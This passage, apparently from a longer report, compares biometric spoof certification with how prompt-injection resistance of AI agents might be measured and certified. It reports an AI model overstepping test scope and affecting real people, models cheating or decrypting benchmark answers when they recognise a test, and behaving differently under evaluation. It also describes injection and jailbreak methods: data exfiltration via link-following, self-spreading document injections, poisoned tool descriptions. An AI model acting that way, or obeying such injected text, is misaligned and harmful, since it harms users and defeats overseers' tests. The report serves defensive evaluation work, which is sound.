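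Chance can't explain that gap. Even if each scenario counts as only one try, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate at 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%. But that bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's was different. Rehberger set up a website so that the agent's own sensible steps led it to run the attacker's code, without ever telling it to do anything harmful. More attempts with ordinary injections might never have found this weakness, so a higher tier has to give attackers the freedom to choose their method as well as more time.

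The DeepMind results suggest that tiers could still distinguish between products despite jumps of this size. With 150 queries, the strongest attacker had a success rate of 13% against Gemini 4 Argon, 66% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 95% against Kimi K3. The three models ranked in the same order against the weaker attackers, but those results didn't show how much resistance would remain against stronger ones. The success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0% in the weakest test in the table to 34% in the hardest. A Tier 2 certificate therefore couldn't cover Tier 3 attacks, just as a FIDO certificate doesn't cover silicone masks.

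### Hours to the first success

AISI reports its tests of jailbreak safeguards differently, by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological weapons. The experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first model, because they could exploit a publicly known weakness. The second required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

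Measuring the hours an attack takes shows progress even when every product eventually fails. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a table of passes and failures would show no progress. Hours are also close to what attack potential is meant to capture, and a buyer can understand them without knowing what counts as an attempt.

But the time needed to find an attack depends heavily on the attacker's goal. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Similarly, an attacker might need a long time to find a way to make an agent steal files, but little time to find a way to make it send an unwanted email. A single time for the whole product would be misleading unless the report named the goal.

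One first success is also a very small sample. Suppose that successes arrive at random at a constant rate, and that a team gets its first after seven hours. The 95% interval for the average time is then:

7 ÷ 3.69 = 1.9 hours, to 7 ÷ 0.0253 = 277 hours

Experts don't work entirely at random, so the real uncertainty may be smaller, but another team could still take much more or less time. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own staff.

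Timm and colleagues express the effort in money. They estimate from their random search that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for those two at $14,000 or more. That minimum applies only to this search method. The test excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, and an attacker who used them might spend much less.

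A rate at fixed effort avoids some of these problems. The laboratory can test many scenarios, give each the same budget and calculate a margin of error. However, the result depends on the size of the budget. Gemini 4 Argon withstood its strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios at a budget of 150 queries and in 66% at 320. Four of the seven models in that study failed in 99% of scenarios at the full budget, so the rate could not distinguish between them.

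Some researchers combine success and effort in one score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each success a score that falls as the number of steps rises. In its experiments, a success that uses the whole budget still scores at least 0.8. An attack that always works but needs the whole budget could therefore get the same average as one that works immediately in 80% of cases and never in the rest. The combined score doesn't show which of these different risks a product has.

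*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps two figures instead: the share of cases in which an attack succeeds within a set number of attempts, and the average number of attempts used, with each failure counted as the full budget. Suppose the budget is five. One attack succeeds at the first attempt in half the cases and fails in the others, while a second always succeeds at the third attempt. Both use three attempts on average:

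First attack: (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3

Second attack: 3

Only the success rates, 50% and 100%, tell them apart.

In draft Tiers 1 and 2, the share of scenarios broken within the budget is more useful than the time to first success, because many products may never fail. In Tier 3, the laboratory should also report the hours and computing cost needed to reach the first success for each malicious goal. If no attack succeeds, it should report the hours and computing cost up to the point when it stopped.

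## Why can a phone tolerate a 7% spoof rate, and can an AI agent?

Android's 7% limit reflects what fingerprint readers could already do, not how much risk a phone's owner should bear. The case for tolerating that rate depends on what else an attacker needs:

1. The attacker must have the phone in hand.
2. The attacker must make a fake of the owner's face or finger, which is useless against anybody else's phone.
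3. The fake must work within a few tries, because the phone then asks for a PIN.
4. A success opens only one phone.

If all four conditions hold, spoofing many phones is slow. Five tries at a 7% success rate give an attacker about a 30% chance of unlocking a phone, as worked out below. To open 100 phones, the attacker would have to steal about 330 and make a fake for each owner.

To spoof a phone, an attacker has to hold it and copy its owner's fingerprint or other biometric. No rule enforces either obstacle, and both are easier to overcome than they sound. A partner or colleague can often pick up the phone, and its screen may carry a print good enough to copy. Google and the FIDO Alliance do have rules that limit the number of tries and what a successful spoof can unlock.

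### What a phone does after a failed try

Under Android's *Compatibility Definition Document*, a failed try counts only if the sensor captures a good enough image and finds no match. Google strongly recommends a wait of at least 30 seconds after five such failures. The phone must demand the PIN, pattern or password after no more than 20. An attacker may therefore get all 20 tries with only 90 seconds of enforced waiting.

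The phone also requires the PIN from time to time, even without a failed attempt, and the rules are stricter for weaker biometric classes. The table combines these rules with the privileges listed in Android's *Biometrics*.

| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can unlock the screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can confirm the user's identity to apps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can release cryptographic keys | Yes | No | No |
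| Longest time before the phone demands a PIN | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Needs a PIN or Class 3 biometric after four idle hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failed tries before the phone demands something stronger | Up to 20 | 3 | 3 |

A thief who starts making a fake after stealing the phone may run out of time. FIDO's Level B allows up to a week to make a fake, but a Class 3 phone requires its PIN within three days of the last entry. This limit doesn't hinder someone who makes the fake before taking the phone.

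Guessing the PIN is also slow. Android's *9.11. Keys and Credentials*, part of the rules for Android 9, requires the delay between guesses to grow exponentially and to be at least 24 hours after 150 failures. Trying the remaining 9,850 four-digit PINs would take 27 years. Current rules also disable the biometric once wrong PINs have triggered the first delay, so the attacker can't go back to the fake finger.

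When a biometric locks after too many failures, Google requires the phone to lock any biometric of a lower class too, but only recommends locking others of the same class. A phone with a Class 3 fingerprint reader and Class 3 face recognition could therefore give two sets of tries to an attacker who has copied both traits.

The ban on releasing keys limits the damage from a break-in but doesn't make one less likely. Mohan explained in 2018 that Google wanted to base what a biometric may do on the overall risk it poses. A photo that fools a Class 1 phone unlocks the screen, but it can't authorise a payment that depends on one of those keys.

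### Five tries at 7%

By the same formula as for repeated prompt injection attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is:

1 − 0.93⁵ = 30%

Five is a realistic number, since the FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five biometric transactions and then switches to a PIN or password. With all 20 tries that Android permits, the chance rises to 77%. The next table compares the classes at their highest overall spoof rates:

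| Class | Spoof rate per try | Tries | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3, FIDO's example | 7% | 5 | 30% |
| Class 3, Android's maximum | 7% | 20 | 77% |
| Class 2 | 20% | 3 | 49% |
| Class 1 | 30% | 3 | 66% |

On these figures, a Class 3 phone that allows 20 tries is easier to open than a Class 1 phone that allows three. The retry limit matters at least as much as the spoof rate, which gets nearly all the attention.

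These estimates are probably too high, because repeated tries with the same fake tend to give the same result. The true chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is probably between 7% and 30%.

FIDO tells laboratories to turn off retry limits during the spoof test so they can present each fake many times. The measured rate therefore doesn't include the protection from retry limits, which FIDO checks separately when it certifies the complete authenticator. Chen and He (2023), in *BrutePrint*, credit retry limits with helping to prevent large-scale spoofing, but they bypassed the limits on the phones they tested, getting unlimited tries on Android and HarmonyOS devices and ten extra tries on iPhones.

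### A face check over the internet

An attacker doesn't have to steal anything to attack remote face verification. To open a bank account in someone else's name, they can use their own phone at home, with nobody watching. They still need an identity document and a fake face that matches its photo.

FIDO's rules for these products are stricter in two ways. The product must limit a user to five transactions, and it must also meet the overall spoof limit of 4%. At 4% per transaction, five independent tries give:

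1 − 0.96⁵ = 18%

An attacker with documents and fakes for 100 people could therefore expect to pass as about 18 of them. FIDO's rule doesn't specify how long the limit of five lasts or how the product should recognise an attacker who returns under another name. The attacker can also use the same fake at another bank. Each new victim requires a new fake, which limits the number of attacks, but using deepfake software in a biometric injection attack makes new fakes much easier to produce.

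### No stolen phone and no PIN

An attacker who targets an agent that reads email or web pages doesn't need the victim's device, or even the victim's name. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a collection by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a website that Ayush Paul built to trick Claude. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Paul wrote on the site that Claude had to identify its user by following links letter by letter. The links Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened.

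Paul had to build only one site, and any Claude user who sent the assistant there could have been a victim. An injection can also spread by itself. Willison also describes an attack by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in Word. Hidden instructions in one document made Copilot copy them into the next document it helped write, which could then infect others. Microsoft had 144 days' notice but had no fix for the whole class of attack when Måløy published it.

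An attacker also loses little when an attempt fails. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports on a challenge in which people emailed an assistant to try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and all 6,000 attempts failed. The closest thing to a lockout was Google's suspension of the assistant's account for receiving too many emails.

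A developer could make an agent stop after several suspicious messages, but then anyone could disable the agent by sending them. A stranger can similarly lock a phone's fingerprint reader with failed attempts, but the owner only has to type the PIN to get in. An agent's closest equivalent to the PIN is asking the user to approve each risky action.

Anthropic tested how well that works with 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode, the safeguards described earlier, would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and people might take more care with their own computers than in a paid study. Still, the gap is large, and it shows why approval is a poor substitute for a PIN. A thief doesn't know the PIN, but a user can approve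 an attacker's command out of habit.

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent is allowed to do. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that in the worst case, an attacker who controls an agent can do anything they could do with direct access to its tools. He recommends an idea from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an agent processing someone's material should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's bank account.

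This resembles Android's rule on keys, because both limit what a successful attack can reach. But the limit makes an agent less useful than it makes a phone. Many people want an assistant so that it can read an invoice and pay it, whereas the owner of a Class 1 phone can use the PIN for payments.

### One text and a million readers

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, highlights the model's results on Gray Swan's benchmark, where a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time. That is a thirty-fifth of the spoof rate that Android allows its best phones. But suppose that an attacker puts an injection on a popular web page, that agents read it a million times, and that the benchmark rate applies:

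0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 expected successes

To open 2,000 phones at a 30% chance each, an attacker would have to steal about 6,600.

The benchmark rate may not apply. Gray Swan selected attacks that had already worked well, so an ordinary injection might succeed less often. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 might succeed much more often, as Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker did in the coding tests.

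When a million agents read the same text, their outcomes are also correlated, because many of them run the same model. Suppose one injection in 500 works on every agent and the other 499 never work. The average success rate is still 0.2%, but an attacker who finds the working injection succeeds a million times. Attackers can test injections on a private copy first, so the expected number of successes may greatly understate what a careful attacker can achieve.

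Even a test with no successes is weak evidence at this scale. If all 6,000 attempts fail, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 0.05%, which would still allow 500 successes in a million readings. To show that the expected number is below one, a developer would need about three million attempts without a success.

Scale helps the defender in one respect, because a company that runs millions of agents might notice the same text recurring and block it. A phone maker never sees the gelatin finger that opened a customer's phone. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an injection endlessly. He places more hope in monitoring, since an attacker refining an injection will probably cause failed tool calls that the operator can detect.

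### Is a low rate good enough?

Willison has argued for years that a low rate of successful prompt injections isn't good enough. When Anthropic reported that safeguards had cut successful attacks on its browser extension from 23.6% to 11.2%, Willison (2025) called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate". Rates have since fallen sharply, and he accepts that training models to resist attacks has made them much harder. But he still advises against any product in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. He writes that the 6,000 failed attack emails provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

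The NCSC objects that a language model doesn't separate commands from data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form that expects data. Programmers can prevent it by telling the database which part is the command and which is data. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully prevented, and tells buyers to beware of products that claim to stop it. He wants ordinary program code to restrict what an agent can do, and says a system may be a bad use for a language model if it can't tolerate the remaining risk. But he agrees that developers can make attacks less likely and less harmful.

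Schneier goes further and says prevention is impossible in the general case, though he agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. One of his readers replied that the paper he linked to was about jailbreaks and didn't prove his claim, and that a different kind of model might avoid the problem.

Anthropic has acted on measured rates. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans would run without asking the user to approve each step. Anthropic cited the study of human approval and the outside firm's test in which no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a similar result for web browsing, where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode and in none of 129 scenarios with it.

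The reasoning is that an attacker has to beat several defences at once. If a model falls for 4% of injections and the safeguards miss 10% of the harmful actions that follow, only 0.4% get through:

0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004

This works only if the two defences fail independently. An attacker can look for an injection that seems harmless to both, which is roughly how Johann Rehberger defeated auto mode. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the website.

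In an article about the earlier Opus 4.5, Anthropic also conceded that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. It left auto mode off by default for large companies and cloud customers so their administrators would have time to review the change. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but he wants more independent tests and recommends running agents in isolation from valuable data.

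The small number of prompt injection incidents supports the developers' case for now. But Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks, still ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language model applications. David C points out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, when vulnerable databases had become part of many websites. Prompt injection could follow the same course as more people give agents access to email and money.

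The critics have the better argument wherever an agent can do serious, irreversible harm. Android's 7% isn't a guarantee either, but the phone has a retry limit and a PIN to fall back on, and the attacker has to start again with every owner. An agent has to rely mostly on strict permissions for that kind of protection, and where they provide it, a measured rate can be a reasonable basis for using the agent. 2,000 successful injections could mean 2,000 fraudulent payments if the agent can send money without asking, but only 2,000 summaries that promote a brand of salt if all it can do is summarise recipes.

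## What would a prompt injection certificate have to say, and who could issue it?

To judge a measured attack rate, a buyer needs to know which agent the laboratory tested, against what attacker and how recently. FIDO's biometric certificates give some of this information. Under the FIDO Alliance's (2024) certification policy, a certificate names the product and its version, the kind of trait it recognises, the test environment, and the level the product reached, with the spoof limit for that level. It also lists the versions of the rules, the date of the laboratory's evaluation and, for remote face verification, an expiry date three years after issue.

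A prompt injection certificate would have to be longer than a biometric spoofing certificate. An agent has more parts that can change, and the certificate would have to define the attacker because no shared standard does.

### A specimen

The example certificate below is for an imaginary email assistant. Its names and figures are invented, and the attacker comes from the draft tiers above. No organisation issues a certificate like it.

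| Line | Entry (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Product | Example Mail Agent 3.2, from Example Ltd |
| Model | Model X, version of 2 November 2026, with thinking |
| Software around the model | Build 3.2.14, with the standard instructions |
| Tools | Read email, search the calendar, send email; descriptions fixed on 2 November |
| Safeguards | Content scanner 5.1, always on; user approves any new recipient |
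| Fallback model | Model W, which answered 4% of test requests |
| Attacker | Draft Tier 2, a skilled person with one week |
| Attack types | Plain instructions, fake system messages, text in images, misleading task steps |
| Attempt budget | 50 practice tries and 3 deliveries per scenario |
| Worst attack type | Text in images: 3 of 300 scenarios (1.0%), 95% upper bound 2.6% |
| Limit | Upper bound below 3% for every attack type |
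| Loss on legitimate tasks | 20 of 1,000 blocked or refused (2.0%), 95% upper bound 2.9% |
| Not covered | Tier 3 attackers, added tools, languages other than English, jailbreaks |
| Dates | Tested November 2026; expires 1 March 2027, or when any part listed above changes |
| Responsible bodies | Laboratory A ran the test; Certifier B approved it |

### Which product did the laboratory test?

The first six lines identify the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration the result applies to. The model's name alone is not enough, because a developer can sell one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos.

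The certificate should list the safeguards used in the test, because they can change the result a great deal. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test of Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the success rate of single attack attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Testing without them is a sensible way to study a model, but customers need a figure for the product they can buy.

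The agent's tools matter for a similar reason. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) compares two of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts. In graphical computer use, the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. WorkOS, which has its own software for restricting agents, attributes the gap to the actions that each agent could take. The tests also used different tasks and ways of presenting the injections, so they can't isolate the effect of the tools. Even so, a result for the coding agent shouldn't be used to judge the computer-use agent.

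The fallback model needs its own line because an older model answered in most of the successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1.

### Attacker, result and side effects

The tier describes the attacker's skill, time and knowledge, and the budget sets two limits on attempts. In each scenario, the attacker can practise on a private copy up to 50 times, then deliver the finished injection to the target up to three times. The scenario counts as broken if any delivery works.

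The result line gives the result for the worst attack type, following the rule for species in spoof testing. In the specimen, the other three types succeeded in 0, 1 and 1 of their 300 scenarios. An average would show 5 successes in 1,200, or 0.4%, and hide the weakness to text in images. Testing four types doesn't require a wider margin, because the product must pass all four. If the true success rate for attacks of one type is 3% or more, the product has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that type, and so at most a 5% chance of getting the certificate.

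The line on legitimate tasks corresponds to the BPCER in spoof testing. Some of these tasks should require the agent to follow instructions in an email, such as a form that lists the documents an applicant must attach, so that an agent that ignores every instruction fails them. The laboratory should also report how often the agent asks for approval, since users may approve requests out of habit.

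The exclusions belong on the certificate itself, because few buyers will look them up in a rulebook.

### How many scenarios?

Suppose that a certifier wants 95% confidence that attacks succeed in at most 1% of scenarios. If no attack succeeds, the laboratory needs enough scenarios to make that outcome unlikely at a true rate of 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n = 299

If attacks succeeded in 1% of scenarios, a test of 298 scenarios would still have a slightly more than 5% chance of recording no successful attacks. Anthropic's browser tests with auto mode recorded none in fewer scenarios, so at 95% confidence they support only looser upper limits on the success rate, about 2.7% for the 110 scenarios with Fable 5.1 and about 2.3% for the 129 that The Decoder reports for Opus 5.

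A test of 299 scenarios is the cheapest that can support the 1% claim, but it is harsh on good products. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would usually fail because one success is enough to fail it. A larger test can allow some successes and still support the same claim:

| Successes allowed | Scenarios needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
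|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% | 57% |

The laboratory has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it began with 299 scenarios and added more whenever an attack succeeded, a weak product would get several chances to pass.

These numbers apply to each attack type, so four types need at least 1,196 scenarios for the 1% claim. The specimen uses 1,200 scenarios and a looser limit of 3%, which allows a few successful attacks.

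More tries in the same scenario are no substitute for more scenarios. Anthropic published a chart of browser attacks in which each bar represents about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, with an attacker who had 100 attempts per environment. At that rate, 2,200 attempts would cover only 22 environments. Suppose that all 2,200 had failed:

If every attempt were independent: upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ 2,200 = 0.14%

If each environment counts once: upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/22) = 13%

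The second figure is the safer one for a buyer whose agent will work in environments outside the test. The many attempts show that the 22 environments withstood a persistent attacker, but they show little about environments that weren't tested.

Scenarios can also be too similar. Three hundred versions of an invoice with different company names would test little more than a single invoice would. The laboratory should therefore draw its scenarios at random from a pool of tasks, senders and goals, and describe that pool.

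### Search first, then measure

The test would have two phases. In the first, the attacker has a week and a set of practice scenarios in which to look for approaches that work, much as Android's testers look for the angle at which a fake face is most effective. In the second, the laboratory draws 300 new scenarios for each attack type, and only the final deliveries in these scenarios count. The total number of runs is manageable:

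4 × 300 × (50 + 3) = 63,600

That is less than a quarter of the attempts in Gray Swan's three-week competition. An AI attacker directed by a skilled person would have to make most of them.

The measured phase needs new scenarios because reusing those from the search would exaggerate the best attack's success rate. If an attacker tries 200 injections in the same 20 scenarios, and each has a true success rate of 5%, there is a 96% chance that at least one will succeed in four or more scenarios by luck. The laboratory would then report a success rate of at least 20% for an injection whose true rate is 5%. CAISI's hijacking tests avoided this by using separate tasks for the two phases.

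Leaving out the search would cause the opposite error, because familiar injections make many defences look stronger than they are.

The attacker should collect successful strategies during the search, and start every scenario in the measured phase with the same notes. If it could add strategies along the way, as in one of Google DeepMind's experiments, the attacker would be stronger in the last scenario than in the first, and one lucky discovery could affect all the later results.

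The laboratory would also have to decide how real the tools should be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of hacking skill in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. The incident didn't involve prompt injection, but a laboratory that deliberately makes agents send money or delete files has the same reason to use simulated accounts.

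### Published or secret attacks?

If two laboratories use the same published injections, buyers can compare their results. But developers can also prepare for the test, as FIDO's vendors can. This is a bigger problem for text injections than for gelatin fingerprints, because a developer can train the model on the exact injections in the test, so that it blocks them without getting better at resisting new ones.

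Keeping the attacks secret avoids this problem but makes the test harder to check. One laboratory's scenarios may be easier than another's. A developer who can choose between laboratories would have a reason to pick the one with easier scenarios, and buyers couldn't tell which laboratory's test was easier.

A certifier could publish the method, the attack types and some examples, but keep the current scenarios and injections secret. Every laboratory would run the same secret set alongside its own search, so that the certifier could spot a laboratory with unusually low rates. After retiring a secret set, the certifier could publish it for researchers to inspect.

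FIDO already requires some test data to be kept from vendors. After a major software change to a certified component, a laboratory may retest it with stored biometric data, but only if the vendor has never received that data, according to the FIDO Alliance.

Test injections are harder to keep secret when the product runs on the developer's own servers, because every injection passes through them. The FIDO Alliance's rulebook requires vendors of biometric software that works with ordinary phone cameras to put the product in a software container that the laboratory fully controls. The vendor has no access during the test and may not keep the test images.

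AI developers are unlikely to hand over their most valuable models in a container. A laboratory could instead test through ordinary customer accounts, under a contract that forbids the developer to store the injections or train on them. Someone inside the company would have to check that it complies. Developers can also hold back test material themselves, as Anthropic did with the 129 web environments on which it tested Opus 4.8, but a buyer has to trust that they did so.

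### When the product changes

Three years is far too long for an AI agent. Anthropic alone released at least four models between September and November 2026. Attackers improve just as quickly, because draft Tier 2 lets them use any AI model on general sale. The specimen certificate therefore expires after three months. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, has a similar schedule of quarterly tests by outside attackers, according to AIUC-1's *Security*, an unofficial summary.

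A certificate can become invalid sooner if the product changes. For remote face verification, the FIDO Alliance requires the vendor to analyse the impact of any significant software update or newly identified vulnerability. FIDO then decides whether the change is harmless or requires partial or full recertification. It gives the vendor at least 30 days' notice before suspending a certificate, then removes the product from its public list without announcing the suspension.

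Anyone can copy a published injection, so thirty days is a long time, and a prompt injection certifier would need to act publicly within days. The laboratory could run the newly published attack on fresh secret scenarios, and the certifier could suspend the product if the attack's success rate exceeded the certificate's limit. The certifier shouldn't suspend a product over every successful attack, because a certificate with a 3% limit already allows for some.

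FIDO's rules depend on vendors reporting their changes. The developer of a hosted agent can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or loosen a safeguard overnight, and the customer may still see the same product name. A laboratory could watch for this by running 50 secret scenarios every week. If it investigated whenever attacks succeeded in two or more, it would catch a rise in the true success rate from 1% to 10% about 97% of the time. It would also investigate an unchanged product in about 9% of weeks, so an alarm should lead to a larger test before any suspension.

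The developer may not control every change. Many agents choose their tools by reading descriptions that other companies write. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a tool changed its description after installation and redirected the user's private messages through another tool the user already trusted. WorkOS cites MCPTox, a benchmark with malicious descriptions planted among 353 real tools. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against some models, with a maximum of 72%.

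For this reason, the specimen fixes the tools' descriptions as well as the list of tools. A customer who adds another company's calendar tool is using an uncertified product, which will frustrate those who bought the agent to connect it to other things. FIDO handles a milder version of the problem by having vendors list in advance the changes a phone maker may make to a certified component. An agent's developer could similarly submit a list of optional tools, and the laboratory would test the riskiest combinations.

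### Leaked tests

Test material can reach a model even when the developer is honest. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that the test's answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where a model can find them during the test. Anthropic also found cases where Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

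Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong, which lowered the model's corrected score only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. A pass mark for prompt injection would be much more sensitive. In a test that allows five successful attacks in 1,049 scenarios, three leaked scenarios could turn a failure into a pass.

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests removing details of particular evaluations from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the case relies heavily on intuition, and the proposal concerns tests of a model's own goals. A certifier could instead replace its secret scenarios regularly, which would be simpler and wouldn't require the developer's cooperation.

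### Models that recognise a test

A fingerprint reader works the same way in a laboratory as in a shop, unless its maker has programmed it to cheat, but an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and act differently. Anthropic warns that a model may behave more cautiously in a test than in real use, which would make it look safer than it is.

Several investigations from 2026 bear on this:

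| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* | Anthropic's audits in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice | 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 32% for Opus 5 |
| peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* | Cheating on a task, before and after adding a line that mentioned a benchmark | Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53% |
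| *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?* | Answers from Opus 4.7 under three framings, one of them threatening | Accuracy of 94–96% under all three, no refusals in 450 calls |

None of them tested prompt injection. The 43% comes from Anthropic's automated audits of its models' behaviour, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored the evidence. It doesn't mean 43% of the results were wrong, and cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction.

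The cheating experiment comes closest to measuring an effect. One added sentence made Fable 5.2 look far more honest and hardly affected its predecessor. But peralice calls the work tentative, and the figures come from a single environment designed to tempt the model. The experiment that showed no effect used an older model and mostly questions where cheating would gain it little, so the two results don't contradict each other.

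An agent that suspects a test could become more or less resistant to prompt injection. It may look harder for hidden instructions, or it may follow them because it concludes that the money and the victims are imaginary. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section titled "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", and a certifier would have to include the same caveat until somebody measures how this awareness affects resistance to injections.

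Peralice's method would be easy to adapt. The laboratory could run the same attacks with and without a sentence telling the agent that it is in a test, and compare the success rates. When attacks rarely succeed, this takes a very large sample: the laboratory would need about 4,700 scenarios under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With a stronger attacker who succeeds 40% of the time, about 80 scenarios under each condition would give the same chance of detecting a drop to 20%.

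A difference would prove that the agent's behaviour depends on whether it expects a test. If the laboratory finds no difference, that is weaker evidence of safety, because the agent might have recognised the test without being told. The laboratory can reduce that risk by making the scenarios more realistic, with long email histories and ordinary errors, but it can't use real victims.

### Who tests agents in December 2026?

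Several organisations already do parts of this work:

| Organisation or scheme | Tests prompt injection? | Sets a maximum success rate? | Issues a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on the agreed scope | No | No |
| EU AI Act and its standards | The Act requires security against attacks | Not in the Act | Only for compliance with the Act |
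| AIUC-1 | Yes | An auditor judges the evidence | Yes |
| HITRUST | Draft rule requires yearly security assessments | Not in that rule | Yes |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Yes | No, it compares models | No |

The two government institutes that helped build Gray Swan's benchmark have the most relevant experience among the public bodies. They publish research and advise developers, but a buyer can't ask either one to certify an email assistant.

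The embedded evaluators have unusual access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators can publish their findings with some redactions, but they examine only the risks their agreement covers. The METR testing that Anthropic cites for Fable 5.1 concerned AI research and development. Evaluators with this access could still help a certifier by confirming which model and safeguards customers are getting.

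Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no maximum attack rate and doesn't mention prompt injection, though it does cover inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The Act leaves much technical detail to European standards. A standard could specify a test like the one above, but a developer can't tell from the word "appropriate" whether 3% is good enough.

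HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, takes a similar approach in its draft requirements for AI. A company must assess the security of its AI system at least once a year, for example by having a team attack it, and deal with the risks it finds. Meeting this requirement shows a buyer that the company looks for problems, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

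AIUC-1 comes closest to a prompt injection certificate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the company behind the scheme, AIUC, first helps the customer fix gaps in its policies and technology. It then tests the customer's agent against attacks that include prompt injection, and an independent audit determines whether the customer conforms to the standard. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the scheme to SOC 2, a common audit report on a company's security controls, and argues that its value will depend on its structure, governance and whether the market accepts it.

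A buyer who sees an AIUC-1 certificate knows that somebody attacked the agent and that an auditor accepted the evidence. To compare two certified agents, the buyer would also need to know the types of attack, the number of attempts allowed and the attack success rates.

### Keeping the jobs apart

At FIDO, working groups write the rules, outside laboratories run the tests, and the secretariat reviews each laboratory's report and decides whether to certify the product. A laboratory is not allowed to tell anyone whether a product has passed.

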